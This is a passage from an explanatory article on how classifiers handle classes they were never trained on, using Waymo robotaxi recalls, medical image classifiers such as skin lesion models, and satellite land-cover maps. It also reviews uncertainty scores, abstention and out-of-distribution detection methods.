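|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on | Wrong action |
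| Construction zones: six events in Phoenix | 3,871 | Drove past signs closing the ramps | Not recognised |
| Construction zones: seven events near San Francisco | Same recall | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes: 11 events | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | Not recognised in eight, unclear in three |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer, then moved off too soon | Wrong action |

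None of these clearly involves an unseen class. Cones, closure signs and traffic police are a normal part of driving, so Waymo's developers presumably planned for them. The car in the flood detected the water.

The flood happened in San Antonio on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Slowing down was the car's fallback for an uncertain situation, but it wasn't enough. The danger depends largely on the water's depth and speed, which are hard to judge from its surface.

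Waymo responded the same day by tightening the cars' operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These limits did not make the software better at judging water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report.

In the first construction-zone events, in Phoenix in April, the cars didn't recognise signs marking the freeway ramps as closed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the seven events near San Francisco on 18 May, the report suggests that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Obstacle avoidance didn't keep the cars out because they drove through the open space between the cones.

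Waymo updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. This is a sensible use of uncertainty because the car can slow down before it is sure, as the simulated car did when its sampled networks disagreed.

The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, says the first eight cars failed to correctly recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The last three drove into a work zone marked out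 by cones, but it is unclear whether they recognised it.

These incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In another case, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and filed both November recalls on the 19th. Waymo had no permanent fix for closed lanes at that point.

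The hand-signal recall followed a crash in May. A robotaxi reached an intersection where police were directing traffic, recognised an officer's signal to stop, and stopped. Passing cars then blocked its view of the officer. Once the cars had passed, the intersection looked clear. The robotaxi set off without a signal to go and collided with another car. Waymo found that its software didn't reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view.

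Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA about a crash in Austin, almost certainly the same collision. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The robotaxi was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

As in Tempe, the system lost information it had already gathered. An uncertainty score computed from the latest camera image would probably not have helped in Austin, because an intersection with a clear way ahead is an ordinary scene. The car needed a record of the officer's last instruction and a rule to obey it until a new one came.

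Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while they were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after that update.

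## What happens when a diagnostic classifier meets a disease it was not taught?

Unseen classes are routine in medicine, whereas none of Waymo's 2026 recalls clearly involved one. A few diseases account for most patients, and the other patients have one of a very large number of rarer diseases, a pattern researchers call a long tail. Developers need many labelled examples to train a classifier on a disease, so they usually cover the common diseases and leave out the rare ones.

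Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that many skin conditions are rare. In the Google dataset they drew on, the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of others made up the remaining 20%. Some appeared only once. At a clinic with the same mix, about one in five skin patients would have a condition that a classifier trained only on the 26 most common conditions couldn't label correctly.

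Teaching a classifier more diseases helps, but some patients will still have diseases it was not taught. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* tested Model Dermatology, which covers 184 skin disorders. It matched dermatologists on two curated hospital collections but did worse on 340 consecutive images from a teledermatology service, because some of those patients had disorders outside the 184. Curated collections can hide this problem because the people who assemble them choose which diseases to include.

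### A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy

Merkel cell carcinoma is a rare, fast-growing skin cancer. It often appears as a firm, painless red or purple lump, which doctors can mistake for something harmless. Suppose a family doctor photographs one and runs a classifier that knows eight categories: melanoma, ordinary moles, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough patch that can turn into cancer), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. Softmax has to divide 100% among those eight. Say it gives 85% to "vascular lesion", which is usually a harmless growth of blood vessels. The error could then harm the patient in three steps:

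1. The doctor accepts the label and tells the patient that the lump doesn't need a biopsy.
2. The lump keeps growing, but the reassured patient waits several months before coming back.
3. A biopsy finally identifies the cancer, which may have spread to the lymph nodes by then and become much harder to cure.

The harm depends less on whether the label is right than on what the doctor does next. If the classifier had labelled the lump a basal cell carcinoma, the label would still have been wrong, but the doctor would probably have ordered a biopsy and a pathologist would have found the real disease. Abstaining would have had the same effect if the doctor had then ordered a biopsy or referred the patient.

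If the classifier labels a harmless condition from outside its list as melanoma, the patient has a biopsy, which corrects the mistake but brings a few anxious days, a small scar and perhaps a bill. False reassurance is more dangerous because the patient then doesn't get the test that would have exposed the error. Unnecessary biopsies may be far more common, though, since most skin conditions aren't cancer.

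A developer could use this difference by requiring stronger evidence for a harmless label than for a suspicious one. Similarly, a self-driving car could be allowed to drive over an object only if it closely matches an item on a list of harmless debris.

### The ISIC 2019 challenge

The eight categories in this example come from a 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Teams submitted classifiers for dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs taken with a device held close to the skin. Earlier studies had found AI more accurate than expert dermatologists, but Combalia and colleagues say those studies hadn't adequately tested AI on diseases missing from its training data.

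The organisers therefore put such diseases in the test set. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, the teams had 25,331 training images in the eight categories. About a quarter of the test set (2,047 of 8,238 images) belonged to a ninth category, "unknown", which had no training images.

The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images from categories absent from their training data as malignant. More than half of the training images showed ordinary moles, so the algorithms weren't simply choosing the most common label. Combalia and colleagues conclude that using such systems in clinics would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

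The 47.1% measures false alarms about cancer. The other 52.9% combines images the algorithms labeled as harmless with images they correctly marked as unknown, so it doesn't show how often the algorithms would have given false reassurance. The number of unnecessary biopsies in a real clinic would also depend on which unfamiliar conditions its patients had and how many of those patients a doctor would have sent for a biopsy anyway.

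### Using some rare diseases to detect others

The ISIC teams had no official training images of the unknown category. But a hospital usually has a few cases of many rare diseases, though too few of each to train a classifier to recognise them. Guha Roy and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from some rare diseases to flag others.

A condition counted as known if it had at least 100 cases, which gave 26 known conditions. The other 199, which were rarer, were divided into three groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. The groups shared no conditions, so the network had never been trained on any of the 65. The test included 1,192 cases of known conditions and 937 of unseen ones. All of them came from the same dataset, so differences in camera or clinic were unlikely to help a score separate the two.

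An obvious way to use the 68 training conditions is to put them all into one "anything else" class. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each condition its own output, although some had only one or two cases. The uncertainty score is the sum of those outputs:

u(x) = p(rare condition 1) + … + p(rare condition 68)

Suppose a patient has a disease that isn't among the 68, and the network gives 30% to eczema, 20% to psoriasis and 10% to each of five rare conditions. Eczema is the most probable label, but the uncertainty score is 50%, the sum of the probabilities for the rare conditions. The score can therefore be high even when no single rare disease has a high probability.

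During training, the network minimised

loss = L_fine + λ × L_coarse

L_fine penalises the classifier for choosing the wrong condition, and L_coarse penalises it for confusing a common condition with a rare one. A λ of 0.1 worked best. With λ at 1, accuracy on known conditions fell from 74% to 51%, and AUROC also fell.

The table compares this method with others. Every row except the last reports results from the same type of network, pre-trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

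| Method | AUROC for unseen conditions | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Largest probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One "anything else" class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| One class per rare condition, with L_coarse | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.830 | 76.3% |

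The rare training conditions helped substantially, and they were more useful as separate classes than combined into one. AUROC was 0.731 with 17 rare conditions in training, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Guha Roy and colleagues see no sign of a plateau and suggest that more rare conditions could raise AUROC further. But each additional group of 17 helped less than the last, so the remaining gains may be small.

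Even the ensemble made so many errors that a clinic would struggle to use it. Its FPR95 was 61%, but the paper doesn't specify which group is positive. The ensemble therefore either accepted 61% of unseen conditions when it accepted 95% of known ones, or flagged 61% of known conditions when it caught 95% of unseen ones.

The ensemble did best on high-risk conditions, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for medium-risk conditions and 0.83 for low-risk ones. Dermatologists had rated each condition by the worst that could happen without treatment. But the high-risk group had only 64 cases and wasn't limited to cancers. It could include hives, for instance, because a severe reaction can occasionally kill. So the result doesn't establish that the ensemble would detect a rare skin cancer.

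Guha Roy and colleagues also assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong label, 0.5 to abstaining on a known condition and 0 to a correct label or a justified abstention. The ensemble's overall penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of unseen conditions. A dermatologist approved these values, but they give a missed cancer the same penalty as confusing two harmless rashes. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, more than twice their share in the original collection. This makes frequent abstention look better than it would in a clinic where unseen conditions are less common.

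### New disease or new scanner?

Guha Roy and colleagues could take both known and unseen diseases from one dataset. Researchers without such a dataset often take their unseen diseases from another hospital, whose images differ in other ways too. A score that seems to detect an unseen disease may then be detecting only a different scanner.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check how a diagnostic classifier responds to a disease it was not taught, and reports tests of 24 scores on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans.

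The tissue-slide network was trained to sort small image crops from human breast cancers into dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and everything else. It was then tested on slides that differed in tumour type, scanner, stain or species. The slides for two of the new tumour types, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, came from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining procedure. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of change.

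| What differed from the training slides | Multi-layer Mahalanobis | Residual | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Tumour type only | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Tumour type, plus scanner, stain or species | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Completely different kind of sample | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Multi-layer Mahalanobis, the best score overall, combines distances from several layers of the network. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which often change with the scanner. This score almost always noticed a new scanner, even though the disease was still breast cancer, but it was much worse at noticing a new tumour type when nothing else had changed. To catch 95% of the neuroendocrine images, it had to flag 84% of the known images as well, and for melanoma 87%. (The paper's written definition of FPR95 is the other way round, but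 its percentages match whole numbers of the 251 known test images.)

A hospital would probably get worse results with this score than Gutbrod and colleagues did. They set the weights of its layers using examples from the same collections of unfamiliar images that they later used for testing, and a hospital doesn't have examples of diseases it hasn't anticipated.

The new tumours aren't strictly unseen classes either. A dividing cell in a melanoma is still a dividing cell, so one of the network's three labels is correct. The test measures whether a score can detect an unfamiliar disease in the background. That is useful to know, but the problem is different when a skin classifier has no correct label for its patient.

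The brain-scan test comes closer to a real unseen disease. The network had learned from MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, and the test included patients with strokes and brain tumours. ViM, a score that combines features with logits, had an AUROC of 0.98 for strokes and 0.97 for tumours. But it also had an AUROC of 0.98 for scans that showed no new disease and came from a scanner left out of training. The stroke and tumour scans came from other research projects, so ViM may have detected differences between the projects instead of the diseases.

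When the network's largest probability was used to detect unseen diseases, the AUROC was 0.63 for strokes and 0.49 for tumours. When the network labelled stroke scans as cognitively normal, its outputs were nearly the same as for known scans with that label, so a confidence threshold would do little to prevent such false reassurance.

In the surgical videos, the unseen classes were instruments, not diseases. The network had learned to recognise six instruments used in gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on images of known instruments but 94% on images of robotic instruments used in operations on pigs. Abstaining on low-confidence images would therefore have removed more of the known instruments than the unfamiliar ones.

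Averaged over the three image types, scores based on features beat those based on probabilities or logits. Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite for everyday photographs, and in the skin study the largest probability beat Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute the skin result to a shortage of data, since their 512 features needed a covariance matrix of 262,144 entries and some known conditions had only about 100 cases. Feature scores may also gain much of their advantage elsewhere by detecting differences between scanners and hospitals, which didn't separate known from unseen conditions in the skin study.

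The right response also depends on which change a score has detected. If the classifier abstains on every image from a new scanner, the hospital can test it on that scanner and perhaps retrain it. The hospital could often spot this change more easily from the image files, which usually record the scanner that produced them but don't record that a patient has a disease missing from the classifier's list.

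### Ink marks and the invisible gorilla

Medical images can also contain artefacts, which are things that aren't part of the patient, such as ink a doctor has drawn around a mole. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to label skin lesions as malignant or benign using images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested how well 40 scores flagged images containing ink or a colour chart.

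Most scores detected an artefact more easily when its colour was similar to that of a skin lesion. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. This is surprising because unfamiliar things are usually harder to detect when they look like what the network was trained on. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts, and many missed a person in a black gorilla suit who walked through the scene.

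The red artefacts might have been easier to detect for some other reason, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts. Detection still tended to be better when their colour resembled a lesion's. They also trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added small squares of varying brightness. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in every image and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, so the effect depends on the features the network has learned.

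Their explanation for Mahalanobis distance is that black or green ink mainly alters features that already vary a lot between normal images. Because the score measures distance relative to normal variation, even a large change in those features adds little to it.

Feature-based scores lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on artefacts with dissimilar colours, while scores based on the network's final outputs lost 1.5 points. Failing to detect ink matters because ink also reduced the networks' accuracy, by 20 points for purple and 9 for black. Ignoring the five combinations of features most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap for several scores. The researchers found those combinations using colour charts and then tested them on ink, so the remedy carried over to at least one other artefact.

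None of the medical tests included an unseen disease. A mole with purple ink around it is still either benign or malignant, so training the classifier on some inked images would probably be better than having it abstain on all of them. The scores may also miss rare diseases whose colour differs from that of typical lesions, but Anthony and colleagues didn't test this.

### What "ungradable" means in eye screening

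Some medical products can already withhold a result. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. An operator photographs the patient's eyes, and the software checks the quality of the photographs. If they are good enough, it recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If they aren't, it gives no result, and eye doctors call the examination ungradable.

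This is a form of abstaining, but it responds to image problems such as blur, poor lighting or a badly aimed camera. A sharp, well-lit and well-aimed photograph of an eye with glaucoma or a tumour can therefore pass the check.

The device then answers only whether the patient has diabetic retinopathy above a certain severity. If a patient has glaucoma but healthy blood vessels, a negative result is correct, but the patient may take it to mean that their eyes are healthy and skip a full examination. Better abstention wouldn't fully solve this, since the device's answer is correct. The patient also needs to know that the device didn't check for other eye diseases.

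Guha Roy and colleagues note that most medical classifiers look for the presence or absence of a single condition, while doctors have to consider a long list of possible diseases.

Other eye diseases can look like diabetic retinopathy. A blocked retinal vein, for example, also causes bleeding in the retina, so the device might mistake it for diabetic retinopathy and still refer a patient who needs care. The FDA said that patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters should not be screened with IDx-DR. This excludes some people with other eye diseases, but it can miss people with early glaucoma, which usually has no symptoms.

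Besides the teledermatology images, the Model Dermatology study used 1,282 photographs from a skin cancer forum on Reddit. The classifier's first choice was right for 43% of the photographs with adequate quality and 33% of the others. A quality check could have led users to submit better photographs in place of the inadequate ones, but it wouldn't have helped the teledermatology patients whose disorders were missing from the classifier's list.

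### The case for "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that every medical classifier should be able to abstain, so that it prompts a second opinion when a doctor would ask a colleague about an unusual patient. They point out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. Like Begoli and colleagues, they use hurricane forecasts as an example of uncertainty that helps people make decisions.

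One of their illustrations uses a heart-disease dataset. They resampled it 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each sample and compared the predictions for two patients. The predicted risks averaged 55% and 65%, but their standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A doctor might order more tests for the patient whose predictions varied more. But the example doesn't involve an unseen class, because each patient either has heart disease or doesn't.

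They also describe a way to decide when to abstain. A correct label costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs α, a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a label with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when

1 − p > α

With α at 0.3, the system abstains when the largest probability is below 70%. The classifier assigns the Merkel cell carcinoma an 85% probability of being a vascular lesion, so the system labels it, with an apparent expected loss of 0.15. The actual loss is 1, because every label on the list is wrong. This rule works only if the classifier is less confident about diseases it wasn't trained on.

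Kompa and colleagues say that a patient unlike those in the training data, such as someone whose organs are mirrored from left to right, should produce high uncertainty. They also say that dropout and ensembles give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, but later results are much less encouraging. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, dropout had an average AUROC of 0.53 on the harder unfamiliar images, barely better than guessing. Ensembles did help in the skin study, but those networks had trained on dozens of rare diseases.

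Another suggestion is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one. A skin classifier might return "eczema or psoriasis" for one patient and only "acne" for another. Developers use data from patients held back from training to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right label, say, 95% of the time on average. If no label is probable enough, the set is empty and the classifier in effect abstains.

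The 95% guarantee applies only if new patients resemble the held-back ones. No set can contain a disease that isn't on the classifier's list. If 20% of patients have unseen diseases and the guarantee holds for everyone else, the sets contain the right disease for 76% of patients instead of 95%.

The case for abstaining is still strong when the patient's condition is on the list but hard to identify. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, which cites Kompa and colleagues, tested this with software that divides a night's sleep into stages. The software highlighted the most ambiguous segments, those with the highest entropy, for an expert to review, and the researchers measured the combined accuracy of the software and expert. Every segment belonged to a known sleep stage, so the study did not test how to find unseen diseases.

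*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends reporting how uncertain these estimates are, partly because patient groups asked for it. One of those groups represented people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer. But a range around a predicted risk wouldn't show that a patient's disease was missing from the model.

None of the skin, slide or brain-scan experiments followed patients to see whether a wrong label delayed their treatment. Such harm is hard to trace because a patient might receive the correct diagnosis months later at another hospital, where nobody knows that a classifier was involved. Anyone who did make the connection would still have to check whether the classifier had been taught that disease, since classifiers also mislabel diseases they were trained on.

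A trial that measured this harm directly would have to be large. In Guha Roy and colleagues' test, about 7% of the cases of unseen conditions (64 of 937) were high-risk. If unseen conditions make up 20% of all cases, a trial with 1,000 patients would include about 14 people with a high-risk condition missing from the classifier's list. Doctors would probably recognise some of those conditions without help, leaving fewer patients whose outcome could change if the classifier abstained.

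## What happens when a satellite-image classifier maps unfamiliar land?

A satellite-image classifier labels places that nobody may ever check, whereas a doctor who uses a diagnostic classifier at least sees the patient. The Dynamic World land-cover map uses pixels of 10 by 10 metres, and the Earth's land surface contains about 1.5 trillion squares of that size. The classifier gives each one a label from a short list, whatever is growing or standing there.

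Errors on a map usually do harm more slowly and less visibly than errors on the road or in a clinic. A car can hit someone seconds after its classifier mislabels them, and a patient with a missed cancer may get worse over several months. A field of sunflowers labelled as maize does harm only when someone adds up the labels and acts on the total, perhaps years later and without seeing the map. No crash or worsening symptoms reveal the mistake. But map-makers often have time to check a map before anyone relies on it, and they can correct it afterwards.

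### Counting sunflowers as maize

Crop classifiers learn from ground samples, which are records of what was growing at particular places. Developers match these records with satellite images of the same places, train a classifier and run it on the rest of the region. Field data for environmental maps tend to come from a few well-studied areas. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, note that biodiversity surveys, soil samples and climate stations are often clustered in Europe or Central America. If a crop grows only where nobody took samples, the classifier probably won't have a class for it.

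Settlements pose the same problem. A classifier that has learned only the housing types of European cities has to give a shanty town one of those labels, and the error would carry over into a population estimate based on the map.

Suppose a region has 100,000 one-hectare fields, and 10% of them grow sunflowers. The classifier has classes only for maize, wheat and soy. It labels all fields of those crops correctly but labels every sunflower field as maize.

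| Crop | True area (hectares) | Area on the map (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Wheat and soy | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Sunflowers | 10,000 | 0 |

The map is right about 90% of the fields but overstates the maize area by a third. The size of the error depends on how much maize there really is:

relative error = unlisted area labelled as maize / true maize area

If a classifier mislabeled 10,000 hectares of sunflowers as maize in a region with only 5,000 hectares of maize, the map would show three times the true maize area. At a yield of 5 tonnes per hectare, the region would appear to have 50,000 tonnes of maize that don't exist. A government that used the map to plan food aid could send too little.

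Developers might not notice that a classifier mislabels unfamiliar land, because they usually test it on ground samples held back from training. If none of those samples came from a sunflower field, the measured accuracy could still be 100%.

If the classifier mistakes some maize for wheat and about as much wheat for maize, the totals for these known crops barely change, but the sunflower errors all add to maize. They also cluster, since farmers near an oil mill are more likely to grow sunflowers. If one district grew all 10,000 hectares and nothing else, the map would show maize throughout a district that has none. If half of that land were switched to wheat the next year, the map would show a loss of 5,000 hectares of maize.

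Figures for forest loss and disaster damage can be wrong in the same way. If a map has a forest class but no plantation class, it may show no loss when an oil palm plantation replaces a forest. A classifier trained to recognize damage only from collapsed buildings may count a flooded house as intact because its roof is still in place.

Map-makers can correct a crop's total area without an uncertainty score by sending inspectors to a random sample of fields. Suppose the map labels 40,000 hectares as maize, and inspectors visit 400 of those fields and find maize in 300. The corrected area is 40,000 × 0.75 = 30,000 hectares, with a margin of error of about 1,700 hectares at 95% confidence. They would also need to sample fields with other labels to look for missed maize.

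This is a good reason to doubt that map-makers need classifiers that can abstain in order to estimate regional totals. But they can't tell from the sample which of the unvisited fields have the wrong label. If they applied the same 75% to every district, the one that grows only sunflowers would still appear to have 7,500 hectares of maize. A correct total also wouldn't help an insurer decide whether one farmer's field qualifies for maize cover.

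### The area of applicability

Map-makers can also abstain by leaving unfamiliar places blank. Global maps often leave out Antarctica, probably because experts can see that the models don't apply there. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, point out that other environments may be just as unsuitable for a model but harder to spot. They propose a way to find the "area of applicability", where a model's tested performance should hold.

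The method uses a model's predictors, which are the numbers it receives about each place, such as rainfall, temperature or the brightness of a satellite image. It has five steps:

1. Put all the predictors on the same scale by subtracting each one's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the model, so that a difference the model largely ignores counts for little.
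3. For each new place, find the distance to the most similar training sample. This is a distance between predictor values, so two places on different continents can be close.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training samples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Leave the place blank if its index is above a cut-off.

Suppose rainfall has an importance of 2 in a model and temperature has an importance of 1. A new place is 1.5 standard deviations wetter and 1 standard deviation warmer than the most similar training sample. The weighted differences are 3 and 1, so the distance is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. If training samples are 4 apart on average, the index is 3.16 / 4, or about 0.79.

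The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which developers divide the training samples into groups and test the model on each group after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for every training sample, using its distance to the most similar sample in a different group. They discard outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, and use the largest remaining value as the cut-off. If the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4, values above 0.7 are outliers, so the cut-off can't exceed 0.7 and the new place stays blank.

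Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint instead used the 95th percentile, as the reject-or-classify rule does. For one simulated map, the change moved the cut-off from 0.59 to 0.64.

They tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks covering Europe. Each task used 25 to 100 sample points and an invented quantity that depended on climate, so they knew its true value everywhere. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was much larger. In one example, the quantity ranged from 0 to 1 and the model had 50 samples. The root mean squared error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The Alps and Norway's west coast were among the places least like the samples.

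Meyer and Pebesma used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Map-makers often use the disagreement between the trees as an uncertainty score, but in this example its pattern didn't match the true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them. Trees can agree about unfamiliar places because each tree makes the same prediction for every value beyond its last dividing point. If the hottest sample came from a place with an average temperature of 25°C, changing the temperature from 30°C to 40°C doesn't change any tree's prediction.

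The size of the area depends on how developers test the model. In another simulation, 500 samples lay in 50 tight clusters. Random grouping gave a cross-validation error of only 0.019, because most held-back samples had close neighbours in the training data. It produced a small area, where the true error was 0.022. Leaving out whole clusters gave a cross-validation error of 0.036 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.046. A blank on the map therefore means that the published error rate doesn't apply there, and a different test could fill in the blank while raising the published error rate.

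### What the mask misses

The mask is poorly suited to detecting an unlisted crop. Sunflowers and maize can grow side by side with the same rainfall, temperature and soil, so an index based on those predictors would be the same for both fields. Satellite measurements might differ between the two crops, but the second step gives little weight to any measurement that the model doesn't need to separate maize, wheat and soy, even if it would make sunflowers easy to identify. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the features of neural networks. Meyer and Pebesma's simulations didn't test for this weakness because the task was to predict a quantity, so there were no classes to leave out.

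Meyer and Pebesma call the area a precondition for reliable predictions but not a guarantee. A model can still fail inside the area because its predictors are missing something, and it can also be right outside the area. When they used the index to estimate the error at each place inside the area, the estimates explained on average only about a fifth of the variation in the true error. The share may be even lower for real maps, since the invented quantities depended entirely on climate.

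A single unusual sample can also bring a place inside the area. If the only sample from a mountain wetland came from an incorrectly recorded field, similar wetlands would pass the test because they are close to that sample. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count how many training samples lie within the cut-off distance of each new place.

They compared this count with the dissimilarity index in two simulations with 100 samples each. Error estimates based on the count explained 74% of the variation in true error when samples were placed randomly and 71% when they were clustered, compared with 57% and 40% for estimates based on the index. They also mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 survey sites. Many places in the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar samples, so the usual mask would leave them on the map with no warning.

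### New classes and new places

In *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (2022), Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues withheld some land-cover classes from training and ran separate tests with unfamiliar regions.

A Dirichlet prior network raises e to the power of each logit, as softmax does, but also uses the total:

α₀ = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_c)

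A small α₀, the sum of the exponentiated logits, marks an image as unfamiliar. Softmax gives the cow (logits of 2 and 0) and the screwdriver (−3 and −5) the same probabilities, but α₀ is 8.4 for the cow and 0.06 for the screwdriver. Energy is −log α₀, so the two scores rank images identically by unfamiliarity.

The main difference is in training, which uses sample outliers as well as known classes. Gawlikowski and colleagues' network minimises two losses:

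loss on known classes = −log p(correct class) − λ_in × s

loss on outliers = H(even split, prediction) − λ_out × s

Here H is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly, and s is the average of the logits after each is converted to a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the logit. λ_in is positive, which rewards large logits on known classes, and λ_out is negative, which penalises them on outliers. Like outlier exposure, the method needs suitable outliers.

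On two sets of sharp aerial photographs, the AUROC for detecting withheld classes was above 0.9. A third dataset, So2Sat LCZ42, was harder. It has about half a million small Sentinel-2 satellite images from 42 regions, sorted into 17 types of urban and natural land, many of which look alike at 10 metres per pixel. The AUROC on this dataset ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, and was highest when the network was trained on urban classes, with vegetation as example outliers, and tested on water. Most maps would include water as a class, though, and most unlisted crops look far more like the known classes than water looks like a city.

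*Out-of-distribution detection in satellite image classification* (Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, shows what happens when a new class appears in a new place. In one test, the known classes were urban land and vegetation, the sample outliers were rock and pavement, and the unseen class was water. The table gives AUROC on images from regions used in training and from other regions.

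| Score | Regions used in training | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet network, α₀ | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Dirichlet network, largest probability | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Classifier trained to tell known classes from sample outliers | 0.86 | 0.54 |

All three did worse in other regions, presumably because known classes also look less familiar there. The last one, which had learned to recognise rock and pavement, was almost useless for detecting water in new regions.

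The 2022 paper tested new places separately by dividing So2Sat's cities into three groups: mainly Europe and North America; China and Japan; and South America, Africa and the Middle East. The network was trained on one group, with the second as sample outliers, and had to detect the third. It generally detected unfamiliar cities, but it did poorly when it was trained on the Chinese and Japanese cities and had to detect the mainly European and North American ones. Gawlikowski and colleagues think the sample outliers, which came from South America, Africa and the Middle East, were too varied for the network to learn a useful boundary.

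Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, tested a method called TARDIS, which needs no labelled outliers. It takes unlabelled images from places where the classifier will be used and groups them with training images that have similar features. If a group contains very few training images, TARDIS treats the images in it as unfamiliar. It then trains a second, simple classifier to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones.

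For new classes, they used EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 Sentinel-2 images of Europe in ten classes, and withheld each class in turn.

| Withheld class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sea or lake | 1.00 |
| Forest | 0.97 |
| Industrial | 0.96 |
| Pasture | 0.95 |
| Annual crops | 0.91 |
| Permanent crops | 0.89 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 0.88 |
| Residential | 0.82 |
| River | 0.81 |
| Highway | 0.56 |

Highways are probably hard to detect because they fill so little of the image. A EuroSAT image is 640 metres across, so a highway 30 metres wide covers about 5% of it, and the rest may be ordinary fields. Even a version of TARDIS given labels for the highway images reached only 0.63, so the network's features contained little information about highways.

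A map-maker should also expect worse results than these for a truly unforeseen class, because TARDIS trained on unlabelled images of the withheld class. However, a map-maker has images of the whole region, including the sunflower fields, before publishing the map, unlike a self-driving car, which can't collect images of obstacles it has yet to meet.

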